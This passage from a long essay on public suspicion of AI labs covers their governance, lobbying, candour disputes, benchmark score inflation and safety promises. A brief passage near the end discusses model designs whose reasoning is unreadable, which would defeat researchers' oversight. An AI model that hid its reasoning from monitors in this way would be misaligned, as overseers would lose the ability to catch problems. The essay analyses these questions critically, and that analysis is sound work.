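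The pledge reduces the founders' financial reasons for putting profit first, but it won't reduce their power. The special share has no economic value and carries 50.1% of the votes, however many ordinary shares they give away. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, it expires only after the group that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days and a 450-day transition has then passed.

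So the share protects Anthropic's mission from impatient investors by giving a few people a great deal of control. This should reassure people who worry mainly about profit, but not those who worry about power. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) raises the concern about power, arguing that shareholders must have faith that the founders "will always do the right thing". The column also cites Anthropic's warning that it "cannot assure" investors it will achieve its purpose, but this is weaker evidence because companies selling shares routinely warn that they may fail.

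The founders don't control the trust's four directors, who could in principle outvote the other three and replace the chief executive. The trust's independence is still hard to judge. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes it as a "modest experiment" in which a large enough supermajority of stockholders can check the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (AI Lab Watch) objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried sees the investors' power as an advantage, because trustees who can lose their positions will avoid reckless decisions.

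According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the agreement that governs the trust was still not public in October 2026. The blogger thezvi read the new filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust can check Anthropic's managers only as long as they and their staff accept it.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle board nominations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has also used an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that does this. On the other hand, Anthropic's trustees, unlike OpenAI's Foundation, have no shares to protect, so they should find it easier to support a decision that would hurt the share price.

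### Lobbying, campaign money and subpoenas

Labs have asked for regulation in general but opposed particular bills. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

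OpenAI's preference for federal rules is reasonable, since fifty different state laws could be a burden. But Congress had not passed any comparable law, so blocking the state bill left the labs free of binding rules. Behaviour like this makes people doubt whether executives mean what they say about regulation, as most of the professors in the 2023 survey already did. Even a lab's own proposals may not reduce that doubt. The Los Angeles Times has called the system that the big AI companies want "tantamount to self-regulation".

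The industry also prepared to spend heavily on the 2026 elections. *$1.5 Billion Speed Bump* (Furlong, 2025) describes Leading the Future, a campaign group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its founding backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up two groups of its own, one for California and one national, to support candidates who favour light regulation.

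Furlong, who works for the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the industry, went too far in concluding that leading AI figures "across the board" were campaigning against any meaningful accountability. A month earlier Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, a milder California bill that requires large developers to publish their safety policies, and Newsom had since signed it. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. This support does not prove goodwill, because a lab that already publishes its safety policies loses little when the law makes its rivals do the same.

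OpenAI caused a different sort of offence in 2025 when, as part of its defence against Musk, it subpoenaed documents from several non-profits that had criticised its restructuring, including Encode and The Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena. The subpoena covered his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group.

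It was ordinary for OpenAI, as a defendant, to ask whether Musk was paying his allies. Its demand for messages with legislators is harder to justify, since Encode's lobbying had no obvious connection with what OpenAI had promised Musk in 2015. Answering such a demand also costs a small charity far more than sending it costs OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that it "doesn't seem great". His comment is stronger evidence than most criticism of the subpoenas, because making it could have damaged his career at OpenAI.

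### The argument from incentives

Many people who suspect the labs would do so even if they liked everyone who ran them. Their argument is about the pressure on a lab, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Large investors expect returns.
2. Returns require speed.
3. Speed conflicts with caution.
4. So a lab with large investors will eventually bend its promises to be cautious.

Anthropic's finances support the first premise. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, which would not quite cover the amount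 due. It had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares, so it could survive a slow year, but it would have to grow a great deal to pay the remaining $825 billion or so.

According to thezvi, Anthropic says in its filing that it will lose to competitors if it doesn't get AI to help build better AI. A lab's returns depend mainly on its speed compared with other labs. If a law slowed all of them equally, none would fall behind, so a lab can sincerely want regulation that it would not impose on itself.

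The third premise is only partly true. Extra weeks of testing delay a release, but banks and hospitals also want models that behave predictably, and some safety work makes models better products. Anthropic goes further and tells investors that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". But it also has a trust meant to protect safety from the pursuit of capability, which suggests that the two sometimes conflict.

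Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless investors can get their way. Airlines and drug companies have impatient investors too, but regulators can ground a plane or refuse to approve a drug. The argument is therefore strongest where outside rules are weak and investors have power over managers.

The labs have three main replies. The first, which OpenAI made in court, is that frontier research needs capital. This is true, and Musk's 2018 proposals suggest he agreed. The need for capital explains why OpenAI needed investors, but not why it had to remove the cap on their profits. It also supports the first premise, since a lab that cannot work without investors has to care what they want.

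The second reply is that legal structures constrain the labs. Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its trust gives directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit with the public benefit. It has also told investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Investors still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic first proposed. They may have accepted the risk or expected the company to give up little.

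The duty to balance interests is weaker than it sounds. Delaware law, which governs both companies, doesn't specify how much weight directors must give to the public. Only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, so a user harmed by a careless release can't sue them for that. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

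Fried and Gioino also discuss Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors similarly ended up harming safety by dismissing Altman. These are only two cases, but in both the directors had legal power and lost to people with more money at stake.

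The third reply is that a lab can oppose one bill without opposing all of them. This is logically correct, and a badly drafted law can do harm. The reply is more convincing from a lab that has supported a specific bill that places a real burden on it than from one that supports regulation only in the abstract. Anthropic can point to its support for SB 53, though the burden on the company was small.

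### When a lab loses money by keeping a promise

Suppose a lab with Anthropic's revenue has promised not to release a model until it passes certain tests. A new model fails one, so the lab holds it back for four weeks and loses customers to a rival. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, revenue is about $1.3 billion a week, so losing 5% of it for four weeks would cost around $260 million.

The lab kept its word at a cost of $260 million, which should count in its favor and shows that it does not always put money first. But that is only about 1.5% of a quarter's revenue, and keeping promises that cost little is consistent with the argument from incentives. On that argument, a lab will break its word when it would lose enough by keeping it, for instance when a delay would give a rival a lasting lead.

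The lab may also have had selfish reasons. Its customers might have punished it for releasing a dangerous model, and a reputation for caution may be worth more than $260 million. Such motives hardly matter on Hawley's account of trust, but they are important to someone who wants to know how the lab will behave when caution is no longer profitable.

Who bears the loss also matters. Founders who own a tenth of the company would bear about $26 million of the $260 million, or only about $5 million if they had already given away 80% of their shares. Giving the shares away makes the promise easier for them to keep, but it also makes keeping it weaker evidence of their goodwill, because most of the money they sacrificed belonged to other people.

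A critic can always find a selfish motive for a good act. If no sacrifice by a lab would change the critic's mind, suspicion has become settled distrust, and the lab can't reduce it by behaving well. A fair critic would say in advance what sacrifice would be convincing. It would probably have to be large compared with the lab's profits, and outsiders would have to be able to check that the withheld model was otherwise ready to sell.

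## Suspicion about candour

A lab is candid when it tells outsiders what they need to judge its claims, including unwelcome facts. Candour is mainly a matter of integrity, but outsiders usually have to take a lab's word for what it has done and why, so those who doubt its candour also lose much of their evidence about its competence and goodwill.

A lab can lack candour by lying, withholding or overclaiming. It lies when it says something it believes to be false, withholds when it leaves out something that would change a listener's judgement, and overclaims when it says more than its evidence supports, which it may do sincerely. Suppose a lab tests a model on 20 exams and it beats its rivals on four. Announcing 20 wins would be lying, publishing only the four wins would be withholding, and calling the model the best in the world because of them would be overclaiming. Outsiders can seldom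 prove that a lab lied, because they would need to know what its staff believed at the time. Most of the well-known disputes are therefore about withholding and overclaiming.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Gebru, Bender and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of the Google authors. According to Data Center Dynamics, Gebru says she refused to retract it without further discussion and told Google she would otherwise resign after an appropriate time. Google replied that it could not meet her demands, accepted her resignation immediately and cut off her email. Gebru says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned.

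Google also gave a scientific reason for rejecting the paper. In an email that Fortune (2020) quotes, its research chief, Jeff Dean, wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and ignored work showing that engineers had partly fixed some of the problems. That is a normal reviewer's criticism. But Google was already using language models in its search engine, so it had a commercial interest in the decision, and outsiders could not tell whether this had influenced the review. A peer-reviewed conference published a version of the paper the following March, which suggests that the work was at least respectable.

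MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by 4 December more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the company had handled the matter and acknowledged that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily". According to TNW, Riedl thought this was a weird way to say "fired". Riedl later called the name "foundation model" a PR stunt.

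The dispute damaged the credibility of Google's research as well as its reputation as an employer. If a company can stop its scientists from publishing unwelcome findings, readers have a reason to discount the favourable ones it publishes.

### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, the board said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. Emmett Shear, the second of two interim chief executives in five days, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The directors' own lack of candour about their reasons made it easy for staff and investors to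 side with Altman.

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the company published a summary but not the full report. According to the summary, the firm found that Altman was dismissed because trust between him and the old board had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal, which is weaker than finding that he had been candid.

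Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave examples that May. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that Toner was still revisiting the matter and cited the review. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a long memo to the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had relied heavily on second-hand accounts, many of them from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

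Together, these examples are fairly strong evidence that several people who worked closely with Altman did not trust what he told them. They are much weaker evidence that he lied, because most concern things he left out. Directors depend on a chief executive for information far more than the public does, and they can demand documents that the public never sees. If directors felt misinformed, the public had good reason to wonder how much it was missing.

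### Agreements that kept former staff silent

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. According to Piper, employees who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. In two cases she examined, the employees had seven days to decide whether to sign.

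Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He accepted that the exit documents should not have contained a provision for doing so, and Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him: "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then reported on company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. The signature does not prove that he lied, because people often sign documents without reading every clause. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism.

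The secrecy of the agreement did more harm to candour than its ban on criticism. Suppose 100 people leave a lab, 30 of them have serious criticisms, and an agreement silences 27 of those. Outsiders hear three critics and reasonably conclude that nearly everyone left happy. If they know about the agreement, they can at least stop assuming that everyone who stays silent left happy.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* drew on this point to suggest a remedy. Some companies post a notice saying they have never received a secret demand for customer data, and take it down if they receive one. Similarly, former employees who are free to criticise OpenAI can say so publicly, and readers can draw their own conclusions about those who don't. Few had confirmed their release when the piece appeared, though some of the others may have wanted to be left alone.

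Anthropic had used terms similar to OpenAI's. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged that it had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them, and would let anyone who had signed one say so.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were perfectly legal. They asked labs to:

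- give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request is the most demanding, because the employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous hotline for staff. A hotline helps managers learn about a problem, but it doesn't help outsiders judge the managers.

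### What the labs leave out of their reports

OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and listed its main sources of training data. The GPT-4 report, in March 2023, left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the computing power used, the training method and how OpenAI had assembled the data. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told an interviewer that the company had been wrong to share so much before.

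OpenAI openly said in the report that it was withholding these details. But the report also included impressive scores on professional exams, and readers who don't know what a model was trained on can't tell whether it had already seen the questions. OpenAI checked and found that seeing questions in training made little difference to the scores, but nobody outside the company could repeat the check.

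Researchers led from Stanford began measuring this kind of withholding seven months later. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was designed to track whether developers were becoming more or less open. It scores each company on 100 indicators, with one point for each that the company's disclosures satisfy, such as whether it discloses its main data sources or the energy it used in training. Companies can contest their scores before publication.

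*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average company scored 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The table shows the scores of five labs.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

The rise in 2024 was due in large part to a change in method. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could be used to publish information the companies had never disclosed. Companies did so for an average of 16.6 indicators.

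The 2025 fall is harder to interpret, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies. Low-scoring newcomers such as xAI don't explain all of the fall, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than in 2024, by 15.5 points on average. The new indicators may be harder to satisfy, but some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

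Over the whole period, the average for the four labs with three scores fell from 44.5 to about 38. Meta and OpenAI, which had been the most open of the four on the index, are now the least open. Anthropic gained ten points and Google gained one, so the index does not show that every lab became less open after 2023.

Scores on the index also reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, and Anthropic did not submit one in 2025, so the researchers gathered its information themselves. Every indicator counts equally, although a lab's energy use matters less to most people than its safety tests. A company could also earn points by frankly describing bad behaviour. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 makes it harder for other labs to argue that openness is incompatible with running a business, but IBM sells mainly to other companies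 and is not competing to build the most powerful models.

### Disputed test results

No company in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it reported results on. This matters because labs use results on these standard sets of tasks to advertise their models, and a lab with advance access to a benchmark could use it to prepare its model.

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known that OpenAI was involved. Tamay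 Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in January 2025 and said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April. OpenAI had used more computing power for its December test and had since changed the model to make it faster and cheaper, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. These differences could explain the gap between the two scores without any cheating, and there is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But OpenAI should have told people reading about o3's score in December that it had paid for the test and seen the answers.

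Meta's dispute, in the same month as Epoch's test, concerned Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena uses the votes to rank the models. Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had reached second place, but the version that ranked second was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. People who downloaded Llama 4 got a different version, which later ranked around 32nd.

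Meta had called its entry "experimental" in the announcement, so it had not hidden the difference completely. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results "a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had left on poor terms with Meta's new AI leadership, but he was also criticising a company where he had worked for over a decade.

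*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. It identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4.

#### How picking the best of many scores inflates a result

Suppose a lab submits one model whose true score is 1,300, and it plays 1,200 matches against opponents of equal strength. It should win half of them. Chance alone gives its win rate a standard error of

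√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,200) ≈ 0.0144

or 1.44 percentage points. For evenly matched models, one percentage point is worth about seven points on the Arena scale, so the score has a standard error of about ten points. A single score is as likely to be too low as too high.

Suppose the lab submits 27 variants, all with a true score of 1,300, and publishes only the best result. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard errors above the mean. The lab can therefore expect to publish a score of about 1,320, which is 20 points above the true score of every variant.

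| Variants tested | Average of the best score | Chance that at least one reaches 1,320 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 2% |
| 3 | 1,308 | 7% |
| 10 | 1,315 | 21% |
| 27 | 1,320 | 46% |

A model rated 20 points above another has only a 53% chance of beating it in a match, but 20 points can move a model past several close rivals. Luck alone can produce a gap almost that large. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069.

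The inflation shrinks as the variants receive more votes. With 12,000 votes for each variant, the expected gain from choosing the best of 27 falls to about six points. If the variants really differ, part of that gain is genuine, because the lab has found the version that voters prefer. A lab can sensibly try 27 versions of a product, but it misleads people if it reports the best score as if it had tried only one, or releases a version other than the one that earned the score.

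LMArena replied that testing before release helps developers find out what people like, and that a company which submits fewer models has not been treated unfairly. This is a reasonable defence of the testing, but it doesn't explain why the number of attempts should be secret. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Several of them disclosed that they work for Cohere, a smaller company that competes on the same leaderboard, but readers can accept the arithmetic without trusting them.

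### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 5 September 2026 a system of about 10,000 OpenAI agents finished a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. Under these equations, a smooth fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The proof is correct, but people dispute how OpenAI came to work on the problem and how it treated two mathematicians with related results.

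On 15 August, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had proved a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They too used a smooth outside force, following a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and had help from several AI models. They had not yet published when OpenAI started. The table compares Buckmaster's public statement with the replies from OpenAI and from Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who spoke to him.

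| Point in dispute | Buckmaster | OpenAI and Bubeck |
|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI began | News of the pair's progress had reached the lab | It heard rumours of two solved Millennium problems and only later realised whom they concerned |
| Human input | Bubeck's claim of "very little" was untrue | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics |
| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck did not want an Anthropic employee as an author of OpenAI's own proof |
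| "Why would you ruin your career?" | A threat | A very poor choice of words, withdrawn at once, after Buckmaster threatened to go to the press |
| The pair's drafts in Codex | He asked whether OpenAI had trained on them and got no answer | Nobody at OpenAI, and none of its agents, saw the work before publication |

The two accounts largely agree on why OpenAI began working on the problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company started on 1 September because of rumours that somebody else had solved it, and TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Altman confirmed this. Many mathematicians would consider it bad manners to rush at a problem for that reason, but OpenAI did not conceal that it had done so.

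Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. An innocent explanation is that the official statement of the problem has four versions, two of which allow a force, and OpenAI says it gave all four to different groups of agents. Its agents also solved the Euler problem without any force, a different result from the pair's.

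Bubeck's phrase "very little human input", which he used in a private message, was at best loose. Whether it is accurate depends on what counts as input. OpenAI says its staff moved agents from other problems to this one, gave them the Euler solution, and passed useful ideas between groups with the help of Codex, its coding tool. None of this required staff to understand fluids, but they did more than enter the problem and wait. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes the result as the work of mathematicians and AI models together.

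The quarrel over authorship may have arisen because Bubeck and Buckmaster had different papers in mind. Bubeck says the question came up when they discussed making Buckmaster the lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge also offered "all the academic accolades" to both mathematicians, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deny Alpöge credit for his own work. But Alpöge was not on the calls, and nobody has published a recording.

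How labs use people's data matters most for trust in them, because so many people put unfinished work into their products. OpenAI first said it had accessed no specific user data but could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

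The two statements are consistent, although the second sounds like a retreat from the first. The pair had been working for about a year, so their earlier prompts could have entered the training data even if the recent ones did not. Their main breakthrough came in mid-August, well inside the two months, so if the second statement is true, OpenAI's model did not learn the decisive step from them. Outsiders can't verify this without knowing which products and data settings the pair used and seeing the agents' logs. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

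Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that mathematicians may now stop sharing promising ideas, since even a rumour can set off a huge effort by AI. Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reports that on 11 September Tao joined 24 other winners of the Fields Medal in declaring that the goals of AI companies were severely misaligned with those of mathematics. Tao grew more suspicious of the labs within months, though his stated objection was to their priorities and not their honesty.

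OpenAI was more forthcoming in October, when it released 722 manuscripts on other mathematical problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI also published estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted, after consulting an independent advisory group. Readers can use the number of attempts to work out how often the model succeeded. Chatbot Arena let companies leave this information out.

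### Can a lab keep secrets for safety and still be candid?

If a lab finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, publishing the full test results would be reckless. The lab can still announce that the model failed the test, describe what it has done about it, and share the details with a government institute. The public needs to know the result to judge the lab, but not the details. A lab can keep information secret for safety and still be candid, as long as it says that it is withholding something, gives its real reason, and does not leave people with a false picture of the risk.

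Outsiders can partly check a lab's claim that it is withholding information for safety, even without seeing the information. One way is to ask whether the stated danger fits the kind of information withheld. A detailed training method could plausibly help somebody build a dangerous model, but it is much less plausible that a lab's energy use could. OpenAI gave safety and competition as its reasons for leaving details out of the GPT-4 report. That explanation falls slightly short on this check, because the report didn't specify which reason applied to which omission.

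Another check is whether the lab withholds results selectively. A lab that really fears helping its imitators should be as reluctant to publish impressive results as embarrassing ones. Its stated reason is also more credible if the secrecy is temporary, as when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 nine months after first withholding it.

The best check on a lab's candour is an independent inspection. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, almost the same access as employees, with exceptions such as the design of its models. OpenAI ran a trial with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, but METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Redaction is a problem if the lab can remove criticism by calling it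 confidential. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions, so readers knew the published findings were incomplete.

Model design is a difficult case because the same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety concern. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which gives safety researchers a chance to notice when something is going wrong. A model with a new design might work better but reason in a form that nobody can read. The lab would have a commercial reason to hide how the model works from competitors, but the public would have good reason to want to know that it exists.

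OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026 on suspicion of sharing information with an outside safety researcher about designs that would make models harder to understand. The three had been warning colleagues about such designs. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that they broke clear rules and that their safety concerns played no part. The company also mentions a breach beyond the one described in their open letter, but doesn't say what it was.

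Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that any company would enforce, and that rule may also have kept outsiders from learning something important. OpenAI could have reduced the conflict by announcing whether its next models would still reason in readable words, without revealing how they work. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, as one would expect given OpenAI's record. This is one blogger's impression, but it fits the view of Mayer and colleagues that people judge integrity partly by past conduct. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it could not decently publish, but after the exit agreements of 2024, fewer people were willing to assume that it did.

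The law can help with outright deception. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make misleading statements about whether they are following their own safety policies. Fortune (2026) reports that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its policy required. OpenAI said the group had misread the policy, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A regulator can punish a statement as false only if it is clear enough to be false, so such a law gives labs a reason to write vaguely unless it also requires them to be specific.

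## Suspicion about safety promises

Suspicion about safety promises is doubt that a lab will keep its safety commitments, or that it could make its models safe if it tried. The first doubt is about integrity and the second about competence. Suppose a lab has promised never to release a model that can break into a bank's computers. A law that imposed heavy fines for breaking the promise might reassure someone who expects the lab to break it as soon as a rival gets ahead, but it wouldn't reassure someone who thinks the lab's tests can't identify such models.

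Labs have made most of these promises voluntarily. The most detailed are in safety frameworks, published policies on the safeguards a lab will have in place before it trains or releases more capable models. Each lab writes its own framework and can rewrite it.

### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The March letter had asked for a six-month pause, but this statement committed its signatories to nothing, so the executives could sign it without changing their plans.

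Some critics thought they were advertising. Bender, who had already criticised the March letter as hype, called the statement "a media stunt" in VICE's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, thought companies like OpenAI wanted people to stop asking about false output and consent for training data.

Other critics believed the warning and wondered why the people who gave it kept building AI. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) quotes Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who called the statement unprecedented and said, "Yet they continue to work on it because of competitive pressures."

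These objections start from opposite assumptions about what the executives believed. If Altman didn't really think AI might kill everyone, he was frightening people for gain, and if he did, he was helping to build something he thought might kill them. His signature could therefore lose him the trust of people who agreed about little else. LeCun came close to making both objections in 2025. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that he called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about very powerful AI while building it, and that he thought current language models were overrated.

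A lab leader can sincerely fear AI, sign the statement about its risks, and still build it. Suppose a lab thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it stays out of the race and 15% if it takes part, because it will do useful safety research and set a good example. But taking part also makes competitors hurry, and if that raises the risk to 25%, the lab has made things worse despite its good intentions. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and a lab's founders have strong reasons to prefer the estimate that lets them keep working.

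The theory that AI labs' warnings are advertising has become harder to defend since 2023. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that in July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that he denied this was a marketing stunt. Someone who resigns has less reason than most to make a former employer's product sound powerful. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the risk of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

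The labs may believe their warnings and still have timed them to suit their own interests. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that both companies were preparing to sell shares and wanted to shape any regulation. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from existing dangers, such as military use.

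As the warnings have become more believable, the other objection has become stronger. Coxon's explanation, in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, was that AI developers either haven't "internalized" the risk or feel locked in a race with people they consider less responsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was pursuing self-improving AI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. His candor won't reassure anyone who fears that competition will override a lab's promises.

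### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that July. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other groups.

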